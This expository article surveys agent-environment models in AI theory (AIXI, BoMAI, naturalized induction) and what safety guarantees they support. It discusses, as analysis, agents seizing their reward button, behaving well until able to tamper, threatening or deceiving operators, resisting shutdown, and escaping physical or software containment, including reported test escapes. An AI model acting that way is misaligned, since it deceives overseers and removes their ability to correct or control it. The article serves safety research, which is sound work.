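# Models of agents as part of their world, and whether they support safety guarantees

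## The agent-environment split and what a safety guarantee needs

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information, acts on it, and does better or worse by some measure of success. Most mathematical models separate the agent from its environment and let them affect each other only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. But a real computer running an AI program is physically part of its environment. It draws power and wears out, and the people around it can copy it, inspect it or unplug it.

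Several research programmes try to remove the line between agent and environment and model the agent as part of the world. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a description of a world that contains the learner. Reflective oracles are a mathematical device that lets agents reason about one another without an endless regress. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of agents whose beliefs are about which computations the physical world runs. Safety is a major reason for this work. A proof that an AI system will behave acceptably applies only to the system as modelled. If the model leaves out the possibility that the system is damaged, predicted from outside or reprogrammed, the proof does not cover those cases. Whether the newer theories can prove anything about safe behaviour that the older theory cannot depends on exactly what the older theory assumes.

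### The loop of actions and percepts

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the doctoral thesis of Jan Leike, has the standard set-up. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns, to every possible history, a probability for each available action, and theorists usually make no distinction between an agent and its policy. An environment $\nu$ is the matching rule on the other side of the line: given a history and the latest action, it assigns a probability to each percept. Policy and environment together generate a probability distribution over whole histories, written $\nu^\pi$, and the value of the policy in that environment is the reward it can expect over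 a lifetime of $m$ steps:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m\right].$$

If the agent's lifetime is infinite, theorists discount later rewards so that the sum stays finite. Each percept can depend on the entire past, so the model covers environments such as a chess game, a stock market, or a teacher who remembers a student's earlier behavior.

An agent that knew its environment would simply pick the policy with the highest value. An agent that does not know it can hold a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments, give each a prior weight, and predict with the weighted average. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write this Bayesian mixture, for a history $h$ and a new action $a_t$, as

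$$\xi(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e_t \mid h, a_t).$$

When the percept arrives, the agent multiplies the weight of each candidate by $\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t)/\xi(e_t \mid h, a_t)$, so a candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes $V_\xi^\pi$, the expected reward under the mixture. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that yields useful information raises the agent's expected later rewards.

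### Realizability and regret

How well this works depends on whether the true environment is in the class. Suppose a machine tosses a coin once a round. Before each toss the agent guesses heads or tails, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The agent starts with two equally weighted hypotheses, one that the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other that it lands heads 20 per cent of the time. Under the updating rule, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The agent guesses the result its mixture makes more likely, and guesses tails when the two are equally likely.

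If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, ten tosses will typically give eight heads and two tails, making the odds $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of the truth. Someone who knew the coin would guess heads every time and earn 0.8 a round on average. The agent falls short of that only in rounds where heads do not yet outnumber tails, and its expected shortfall over infinitely many rounds totals 4/3 of a single reward. This shortfall is the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the environment. *The New AI* uses the same standard, an infeasible policy that requires knowing the environment in advance.

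Suppose the machine now alternates strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. The odds are 4 to 1 after every head and return to 1 to 1 after every tail. The agent guesses tails at 1 to 1, just before each head, and heads at 4 to 1, just before each tail, so it is wrong in every round. Someone who knew the pattern would be right in every round, so the agent's regret after 100 rounds is 100. If it guessed heads at even odds instead, it would still be wrong every second round. The agent fails because this example violates realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Adding strict alternation as a third hypothesis fixes this even at a prior weight of 1 per cent, since the agent then errs only in rounds 2 and 4.

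The general theorems also depend on whether the mixture contains the true environment. If it does, with positive weight, the agent's predictions converge with probability one to the true probabilities of what it will see under the policy it follows. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on its total prediction loss proportional to the logarithm of $1/w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. Without realizability, the guarantee is weaker. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the mixture still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, though this did not help the agent above, whose two coin hypotheses were both bad. They also point out that the mixture's weights may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages or hidden causes may be arbitrarily wrong.

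The coin example is also easier than most environments because the agent sees the result of the toss whatever it guesses. In most environments, an agent learns what an action does only by taking it, and some actions cannot be undone. Realizability alone is therefore not enough for low regret. Even if the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, the agent may take a harmful, irreversible action before it has enough evidence to identify that hypothesis.

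### AIXI, the limiting case

One very wide choice of class takes in, roughly, everything that an ordinary computer program could produce. Marcus Hutter proposed the resulting agent, AIXI, in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line, which in the notation used so far becomes:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\,\sum_{i=t}^{m} r_i\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

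The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal computer, and each program $q$ that runs on it is a possible environment. Given the agent's actions $a_{1:m}$ from step 1 to step $m$, the program outputs the percepts $e_{1:m}$. The last sum includes every program whose output matches the past and one imagined future, and it weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The square brackets contain the rewards of the imagined future. The alternating maxima and sums then work backwards from the end of the agent's life, maximizing over its actions and averaging over percepts, which it does not control.

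*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer introduction to the theory, assumes nothing about the environment except that it is sampled from a computable distribution. Under assumptions of this sort, it can be proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, and that a variant of AIXI eventually earns as much reward as a fully informed agent could. Demski and Garrabrant observe that all such results about AIXI's *actions* assume realizability. The simplest result, that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior, is little more than a restatement of AIXI's definition. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) says more generally that Bayesian agents of this kind typically function well only if the true environment is in the class of environments they consider.

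AIXI cannot be run as a program. Hutter calls the finite-lifetime version limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to its choices, but there is no way to tell from them how close they are. Simplified versions can be run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence and names uncomputability as the main difficulty.

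For a theory of agents in the world, the more serious consequence is that AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class. Its candidate environments are all things that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than that. A world that contains an AIXI agent is therefore not one that an AIXI agent can consider, and realizability fails as soon as two of them meet. (Game theorists know the demand that each agent give positive probability to what the others really do as the grain of truth problem.)

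### What the split stipulates

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, an agent whose policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". The fixed policy is one of three assumptions, each of which corresponds to a specific part of the mathematics.

In the distribution $\nu^\pi$, every action comes from the policy $\pi$, whatever has happened before. AIXI's formula also builds this assumption into planning, because each later $\max$ stands for a choice that the same maximizer will be there to make.

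The policy also affects the distribution only through the actions it picks. The model has no symbols for the processor's heat, the electricity bill or the hours spent computing, so these can have no effects in it.

Finally, the environment responds to actions and not to the policy $\pi$ itself, because the function $\nu$ takes only a history and an action as inputs. The environment must therefore treat two policies the same if they have behaved identically so far, even if only one of them would betray its employer tomorrow.

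Demski and Garrabrant, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this picture "dualistic" and contrasted it with embedded agency in a survey they first released in 2018 and substantially updated in 2020. Their dualistic agent, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Their embedded agent, Emmy, lives inside the game. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she must model, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. From these four features they derived four groups of open problems: how such an agent should decide, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can build or become a more capable successor without losing its goals, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

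Theories of rational choice disagree about the third stipulation. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. The standard test case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. The causal reasoner defects, because its choice does not influence the copy's and defecting yields 1 more against either move. The evidential reasoner cooperates, because the copy will make the same choice and 2 is better than 1. However, the evidential rule cannot evaluate an action that the agent is certain it will not take, because conditioning on that action means dividing zero by zero. The dualistic model builds in the causal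 view. The mixture's weights change when a percept arrives, never because of the agent's own action, and the agent holds the environment fixed when it compares two policies. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the agent therefore evaluates a change in its own action as if the copy's behavior would stay the same.

### What makes a theorem a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, an agent will or will not behave in a specified way. To judge one, a reader needs to know what it assumes, what behaviour it guarantees or rules out, and whether anyone could check the assumptions for a real system, which is not a mathematical question.

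AIXI's optimality theorems fail the second of these requirements, regardless of the third. Their conclusions are about reward, and high reward is compatible with almost any conduct. If the easiest way to earn reward is to threaten the person who gives it, an agent with low regret will make those threats efficiently. A regret bound becomes a safety guarantee only with a further argument that the reward tracks what people want, including in situations that only a very capable agent would bring about.

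A clearer example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 and which Demski and Garrabrant discuss. An agent has a fallible proxy for how good actions are. Its designers supply a trusted probability distribution over actions, under which the proxy's average error is at most $c$. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of the trusted distribution, rather than taking the action with the best score. In the worst case all the error is in that top fraction, so the agent overestimates the goodness of its choice by at most $c/f$ in expectation. If $c$ is 0.001 and $f$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.01. The assumptions and conclusion are explicit, and the proof takes one line, but the assumptions are hard to check. Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate $c$. They add that a quantilizer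 has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. The theorem applies only to decisions made by the rule, and the dualistic model takes for granted that the rule will survive.

Demski and Garrabrant argue against relying on long testing in place of proofs. Suppose that programs of length $L$ should print only 1s, that a single 0 is a catastrophe, and that nobody can understand the code. Some of these programs print 1s for a very long time and then a 0. To be certain that a given program is not one of them, an observer would have to watch it for as long as the slowest of these programs takes to fail, and that time grows with $L$ faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of the same length does not solve the problem. The argument applies when the observer knows nothing about the code and needs certainty, so it does not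 rule out combining tests with some understanding of how a system works. But a run of good behaviour alone is weak evidence about a system that might behave differently later.

### Five safety questions

Demski and Garrabrant give no definition of a safety guarantee, and they warn against drawing a straight line from each of their puzzles to a way in which real AI systems fail. They offer the list as a set of confusions about agency, in the hope that clearing them up will let later developers be confident in how their systems behave. Their problems nonetheless yield five questions that a guarantee for a machine in the world would have to answer:

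1. Will the agent avoid damaging the hardware it runs on?
2. Will it leave its reward and its observations alone, or tamper with them?
3. How will it behave when other agents can predict it, or are copies of it?
4. Will it let people shut it down or alter its policy?
5. Can hypotheses in which somebody is simulating it, and controls what it sees, steer what it does?

The dualistic model can represent tampering. The reward is part of the percept, and the percept depends on past actions, so in some environments a sequence of actions seizes the reward channel. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the designers reward AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI will work to control the button, because that yields more reward than doing what the designers intended, and that it may behave well until it has the means. Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system the way people do with drugs,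 because it would die and lose the long-run reward, though he also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as possibilities. His reason holds only where tampering is fatal. An agent that could secure the signal and keep operating would have no such motive to abstain, so the standard model's answer to the second question is bad. Daniel Dewey's proposal changes that answer while keeping the split, by having the agent evaluate its plans with its present utility function instead of predicting what the reward channel will deliver. Plans to hijack the channel then lose their appeal, and the difficulty becomes specifying the utility function.

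AIXI's class contains every program, so it also includes simulation hypotheses, in which a program simulates a whole world whose intelligent inhabitants decide which percepts to send. Demski and Garrabrant name the resulting problem "benign induction" without analyzing it, but it fits their general observation that a sufficiently rich space of candidates will contain some that pursue their own ends. The bound on prediction loss gives limited protection because it limits the total error, not its timing, and an adversary allowed only a few errors can save them for when they do the most harm.

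The model can represent only some effects of hardware damage. It can represent a world in which some action makes all later rewards zero. It can also represent the loop stopping, because the theory allows an environment's probabilities to add up to less than one and treats the shortfall as the chance that no further percept arrives. The agent earns nothing after the loop stops, so an agent with only positive rewards has a reason to avoid stopping, and an agent that expects mostly negative rewards has a reason to seek it. The model cannot represent a half-broken processor that keeps choosing actions, but chooses them badly. It also doesn't tie the agent's existence to a particular machine. For example, Hutter tentatively expected AIXI to be willing to commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to believe that it would receive maximal reward forever afterwards.

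The missing slot for $\pi$ becomes a problem when other agents predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer's decision depends on what the applicant *would* do when left alone with the goods, which is a fact about the policy that no action has yet shown. An agent that learns by occasional random experiments may even conclude that stealing is worthwhile, because the interviewer does not foresee a one-off random theft but does foresee a settled policy of theft. The problem also affects ordinary learning algorithms. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents that learn a value for each action may fail to converge to an optimal policy when rewards or transitions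 depend directly on the policy.

Shutdown can mean cutting off an agent's reward or altering the agent itself. A switch that cuts off reward is part of the environment, and a reward maximizer has a clear incentive to keep people away from it. But suppose that engineers replace $\pi$ with $\pi'$ at step 100. The distribution $\nu^\pi$ cannot represent this change, because it draws every action from $\pi$. The nearest substitute is an environment that ignores the agent's outputs after step 100 and behaves as if the actions came from $\pi'$. An agent with that hypothesis can predict that it will lose influence, but in its model it continues to observe and choose actions with its memory and goals intact. It cannot consider what it would be like to have different goals, or whether its successor will carry out its current plan. A theorem in this model may therefore show that an agent has no incentive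 to interfere with its overseers, but it cannot show what happens after they, or an accident, have altered the agent.

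## The boxed agent, a guarantee that keeps the split

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) have already proved a safety theorem about reward tampering while keeping the agent separate from its environment. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, they describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a relative of AIXI that, under stated assumptions, eventually has no incentive to gain power over the outside world. Theories that drop the separation should yield a result that this theorem does not.

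### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI's life consists of episodes of $m$ steps each. At the start of episode $i$ it picks the single most probable environment in its class, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, instead of averaging over all of them. It then follows the policy

$$\pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\left[\,r_{(i,0)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)} \,\middle|\, h_{<i}\right],$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the history before the episode and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$. Rewards from later episodes are missing from the sum, so the agent will not give up any reward now in order to earn more later. This is what "myopic" means here.

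The agent's computer sits in a locked room with a human operator. The agent acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends. The door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode has a time limit, and the next one starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

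The agent's text can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so a plan to gain power outside cannot raise the total reward that the agent is maximizing. Cohen and colleagues include the operator to score work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, and do not count the operator as a safety measure.

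The agent also has to learn without trying actions that cannot be undone. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), an online post about an early version of the design, explains why the agent should not explore by itself. A sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this was not "a weird cheat code". Instead, a second person, the mentor, chooses all the actions in some episodes. The probability $p_i$ that the mentor takes over episode $i$ is $\eta$ times the information the agent expects to gain by watching, up to a maximum of 1. The agent therefore expects to learn at least $p_i^2/\eta$ from that episode. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so the expected sum of all the $p_i^2$ is finite and $p_i$ tends to zero. The agent's expected reward per episode still ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

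### The tampering hypothesis

The argument about the door shows that influencing the outside world is in fact useless to the agent. But the agent acts on its beliefs, which it has to learn from experience.

Suppose the operator enters a reward of 0.6 and the computer stores 0.6 in a memory cell. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number the operator entered, and another is that it is whatever the cell contains, even if somebody changes the cell later. As long as nobody changes it, the two hypotheses give every percept the same probability, so Bayesian updating multiplies their weights by the same factor and their odds never change. But the best plan under one hypothesis differs from the best plan under the other. Under the memory-cell hypothesis, the agent may get more reward by tricking the operator into starting, after the episode, a process that leaves a 1 in the cell.

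The dualistic model can represent this hypothesis about reward tampering as an ordinary environment. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram of a set-up does not establish that the agent in it will behave well. Since experience cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, they use the prior to choose.

### A prior that charges for memory

In this construction, every candidate environment is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each machine has two work tapes, one with a fixed length of $\ell$ cells and one that is endless. During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes percepts, but it can move only along the short tape. Between episodes, it can use the endless tape but cannot write percepts. Each machine's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where the designers choose $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

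While the door is shut, only the contents of the room affect the next percept. An accurate model can therefore treat the outside world as frozen and update it after the episode, when using memory carries no penalty. The tampering hypothesis must compute during the episode, on the short tape, what the operator will do after leaving and what the memory cell will contain as a result, because the current episode's reward depends on it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a hypothesis that needs 20 more cells starts with $10^{-20}$ of the weight, other things being equal, and no evidence from an untampered computer will make up the difference.

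Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extended the memory penalty to the machine's internal states, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell of memory. Otherwise, a hypothesis could have stored information in its states without penalty.

The theorem uses the term *benign* for the hypotheses that the designers want. A hypothesis is benign if the rewards it predicts match some real feature of the world under every possible sequence of actions, and if that feature does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the later contents of the memory cell are not. An agent that plans with a benign hypothesis expects no benefit from changing the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious.

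Their main assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any hypothesis that is not benign, but still predicts accurately what the agent will see under its actual policy, needs more memory than the true environment $\mu$. The theorem is then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\,\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\right] = 1.$$

The proof combines three facts. With probability one, the agent's chosen hypothesis eventually becomes accurate about what the agent will see. With a probability that approaches one as $\beta$ shrinks, the chosen hypothesis eventually needs no more memory than $\mu$. Under the assumption, any accurate hypothesis that needs no more memory than $\mu$ is benign. The proof also shows how the remaining risk depends on the size of the memory penalty. If $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the combined weight of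 all the hypotheses that need more memory, the probability that the agent keeps returning to those hypotheses forever is less than $1/c$.

A model can therefore be dualistic and still address reward tampering. The theorem rules out a lasting incentive to tamper from outside the room, while AIXI's optimality theorems do not.

### Doubts about the memory assumption

Like AIXI's theorems, this one requires realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy. To meet this requirement, the agent would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" but hope that designers can later carry its features over to a practical system.

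The intuition behind the memory assumption is that modelling a room and the world around it takes more memory than modelling the room alone. As evidence, the paper uses a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks. For each of ten tasks, it takes the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compares the width of the network's largest layer with the number of variables that describe the task. The widths were 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24 variables.

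The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. Two tasks with the same number of variables differed by a factor of four, and the networks were just those that people had submitted. The data also do not include the comparison that the assumption concerns, between a system and a larger system that includes it. The assumption's wording is another reason for doubt, because the true environment has to be right about every possible action, while its rivals have to be accurate only about what happens under the agent's actual policy. A rival might save memory on parts of the room that never come up and use it for events outside.

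Critics had questioned the role of memory before the assumption took this form. The version discussed in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* penalized computing time and included a chamber that would give the operator amnesia. One commenter argued that a theorem about the limit needed neither, because a hypothesis loses weight whenever it mispredicts what the agent sees, so the agent could act on a false belief about tampering only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted to prove that the agent becomes safe without first trying dangerous policies. The commenter thought the theorem still relied on trial and error to exclude other harmful hypotheses. Cohen and his co-authors later dropped the amnesia chamber and replaced the prior and two of the assumptions.

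The revised theorem still gives no bound on $i_0$, the episode after which the agent is safe. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that a single bad episode could be a disaster. He worried about hypotheses that simulate a world whose inhabitants predict the operator correctly for a long time, then send a false output to gain influence over our world. Cohen estimated that, in the early version, such hypotheses had about a one in five chance of dominating at some point. The later prior limits memory only during episodes, so the inhabitants could still do much of their thinking between episodes.

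Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early episodes, the agent will quickly learn that it gets no reward once the door opens. It should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly. They concede that some readers will see this argument as hand-waving.

### The room, the computer and the operator

The memory assumption depends on the walls. If the agent's text could set off events outside them that changed its reward within the same episode, the true environment would not be benign. But the true environment is a perfectly accurate model of itself and cannot need more memory than itself, so the assumption would be false and the theorem would no longer apply.

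Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that is meant to prevent this. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between one layer and the next and a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals, around the outside. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Their argument that no useful information escapes has three premises:

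- Information travels only by matter waves such as sound, by packets of matter, by light or by gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control the emission of particles that pass through glass.

They leave one engineering problem open, which is how to damp the vibrations in the solid support that holds up the inner box.

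These are claims about physics and construction, and the people who build and staff the room, not the learning algorithm, would have to make sure they are true. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that people would shut the agent down or change the room if they learned of a new channel, but he admitted that they could not detect signals of a kind they did not know existed. A commenter replied that such a room still could not be trusted with a superintelligent system, because an unknown channel might let it act on the outside world. Elsewhere in the discussion, Cohen wrote that the agent lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure".

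The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The paper mentions this in passing, as an assumption behind all results in computer science, but it matters more than usual here because the agent learns from the rewards in its memory. If someone overwrote a stored 0.6 with a 1, the agent's records would support the tampering hypothesis. The proof disfavors that hypothesis by penalizing memory use, and it relies on other people to prevent the tampering. For the same reason, it does not cover an agent whose processor is damaged or whose policy someone has altered.

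The operator is on the agent's side of the wall, and the theorem does not protect them. The agent earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. The agent would say no even if the correct answer were yes, because its reward stops if the operator leaves for the hospital. An agent that stands to lose reward when the door opens has a reason to keep people from opening it, so the design does not handle shutdown well either.

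Cohen accepted that the agent can do only tasks that the operator can score without leaving the room. He thought designers could fix deception inside the room by trial and error, since the agent would have no aims outside it. Dai replied that an agent that manipulates its operator might still release persuasive and harmful ideas into the world as a side effect. Cohen thought an extreme outcome of this kind was unlikely because nothing in the agent's objective favours it. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

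The test environments that AI developers use today are mostly software, and they have not always stayed closed. In 2026 OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic, in a separate disclosure, acknowledged that AI agents had reached outside organizations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's cases happened in misconfigured tests.

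## Naturalized induction and the attempt to predict one's own actions

The theorem about BoMAI relies on people to keep the agent's computer intact. The agent cannot be expected to do this itself, because its hypotheses are about the percepts it will receive and don't include a machine on which its choices depend. Between 2013 and 2015, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares argued that a learner in the real world needs a different kind of hypothesis, one that describes a world containing the learner and specifies where in that world its observations and actions are. They used the term naturalized induction for the problem of using such hypotheses to infer predictions or general descriptions from past observations.

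### Bridge rules

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), a post based on notes by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with an agent called Cai, which sees only colours. Cai sees four patches at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next four. It supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that the tiles are white, black or grey and change from moment to moment by fixed laws, and that each patch comes from one of the four tiles next to it.

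To predict colours, Cai needs a description of the grid and its laws, and also a rule that links tiles to colours, for example that black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. This is a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that says where in the physical world the agent's observations and actions are located. Bensinger gives Cai two rival hypotheses. The first combines the simple bridge rule above with complicated laws, in which grey and white neighbours swap shades, with several exceptions for tiles caught between others. In the second, the swap is the only law, but the bridge rule makes an exception for a grey tile to the north, which looks cyan. Both hypotheses fit every colour Cai has seen, but they predict different colours later.

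Past observations cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, so the agent's prior has to weigh complexity in the laws against complexity in the bridge. Bensinger points out that if the prior penalizes complicated bridges too lightly, the agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some elaborate experience. If it penalizes them too heavily, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states. He does not propose how to weight the two. In a sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) admitted that bridge hypotheses are "extremely awkward". Designers might set the relative penalties wrongly, or find a scheme that works for one kind of brain and fails once the brain expands onto new hardware.

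AIXI also has a bridge rule, but it is fixed. AIXI's percepts are whatever the environment program writes on its output tape, and the agent cannot doubt this or learn an alternative. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) paraphrases the question behind such a prior as "What sort of universe will go out of its way to tell me this?" He wanted an agent that looks for the simplest lawful world in which its data would arise in the ordinary course of events. Such an agent could also have bridge rules for its decisions and memory, so it could consider what would happen to them if somebody changed the chip.

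### The anvil

Suppose AIXI, which is uncomputable, could somehow run on a chip that controls a robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step. It could pick up an anvil and drop it on the chip, which it has never done before. Two groups of programs fit everything it has seen. Under the first group, which has 99 per cent of the weight, the reward stays at 0.5 after the drop, and under the second it rises to 0.6. The expected reward per step is then 0.501 with the drop and 0.5 without it, so the robot drops the anvil and destroys itself.

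If one per cent of the weight moves from the first group to programs under which every later reward is zero, the expected reward after the drop falls to 0.496, and the robot leaves the anvil alone. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends on how much weight it gives to these programs.

Bensinger argued that it would give them far too little. If all the agent's experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that its camera lens gets dirty, it might expect a better view once the camera is gone. He considered adding programs that halt, or a special symbol that no other symbol may follow, but thought neither would help. He argued that for any program that reproduces the agent's past and then stops, a simpler one reproduces the same past and carries on.

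Bensinger's post is a dialogue in which Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, offers a counterexample. After the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a predictor with AIXI's prior would readily expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that a robot's experience up to the edge of a cliff goes up and down irregularly and looks nothing like a countdown.

He does not prove that a program that carries on is always simpler than one that stops, and this is not obvious. A program that simulates the physics of the room and reads the percepts off one particular chip needs a rule for what to do once the chip is scrap metal. A rule for reading scrap metal as if it were still a chip might take more bits than a rule for stopping. Which program is simpler depends on the bridge rule implicit in it, and AIXI's prior was not designed with bridge rules in mind.

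### Learning from lesser damage

Xia's other defence is that AIXI could learn caution without any idea of death. Engineers could hold a magnet to one of the robot's fuses, let it see its right arm slow down, and lower its reward. After many small injuries the agent would have an accurate model of its hardware and would predict that large injuries are worse.

Bensinger objected that such punishments teach the agent to predict its trainers. If the trainers fail to recognize a danger, they won't punish the agent for it, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. Small punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the foot of the cliff. Since the punishments come only when someone is there to press the button, an agent that reasons well will suspect that the cliff is harmless when nobody is watching, and may try it. Some kinds of tampering could also erase the agent's memory of having been punished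 for them.

These objections are weaker if the injury itself lowers the reward. A reader of the post described an AIXI running on machines in several cities that pool their data. When one machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. If its reward falls as a result, it can learn by ordinary induction that losing a machine lowers reward, and extrapolate to losing them all. Another reader asked why a blank input from one city should matter to the agent. The first replied that even a naturalized reasoner should not mind the loss if it did not hinder the reasoner's goals.

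AIXI would learn less from watching someone else's accident. One commenter imagined two identical agents that study each other and themselves in mirrors until one sees an anvil crush the other. A second commenter replied that the survivor's percepts continue, so the twin's destruction is just another observation. The survivor's hypothesis class also excludes a full model of the twin, for the same reason it excludes AIXI itself. People learn about brain damage from other people because they believe they are the same sort of thing, but AIXI has no hypothesis that it is the same sort of thing as its twin.

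In the same discussion, Bensinger wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. He also agreed with a parent who remarked that children avoid fatal mistakes largely because adults stop them. He thought the right kind of hypotheses might be necessary for caution but would not be sufficient.

How well the lesser-damage reply works depends on where the damage is. If the magnet sits between the chip and the robot's arms, the right arm goes up when the chip selects "raise the left arm". For AIXI this is an ordinary fact about the environment, so it can learn how its actions now work and that magnets make them less effective.

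If the magnet is on the chip, the chip selects a different action from the one AIXI's formula prescribes, and AIXI's record contains that action as if AIXI had chosen it. Because AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence about the world, it can learn that the action had bad results, but not that the magnet produced the action. When it plans for the next magnet, it will assume that it will choose well. Lesser damage can therefore teach AIXI to protect its limbs, sensors and income, and AIXI may protect its chip as a side effect, but such damage cannot teach it that its choices come from the chip.

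### Death as missing probability

AIXI needs none of the additions that Bensinger considered in order to represent the end of all percepts, because the probabilities in its environments may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the probability of death in environment $\nu$, after history $h$ and action $a$, as the missing part:

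$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy takes a history that ends in a percept and returns the next action. The gap was in the theory from the start because some programs compute forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can exclude them.

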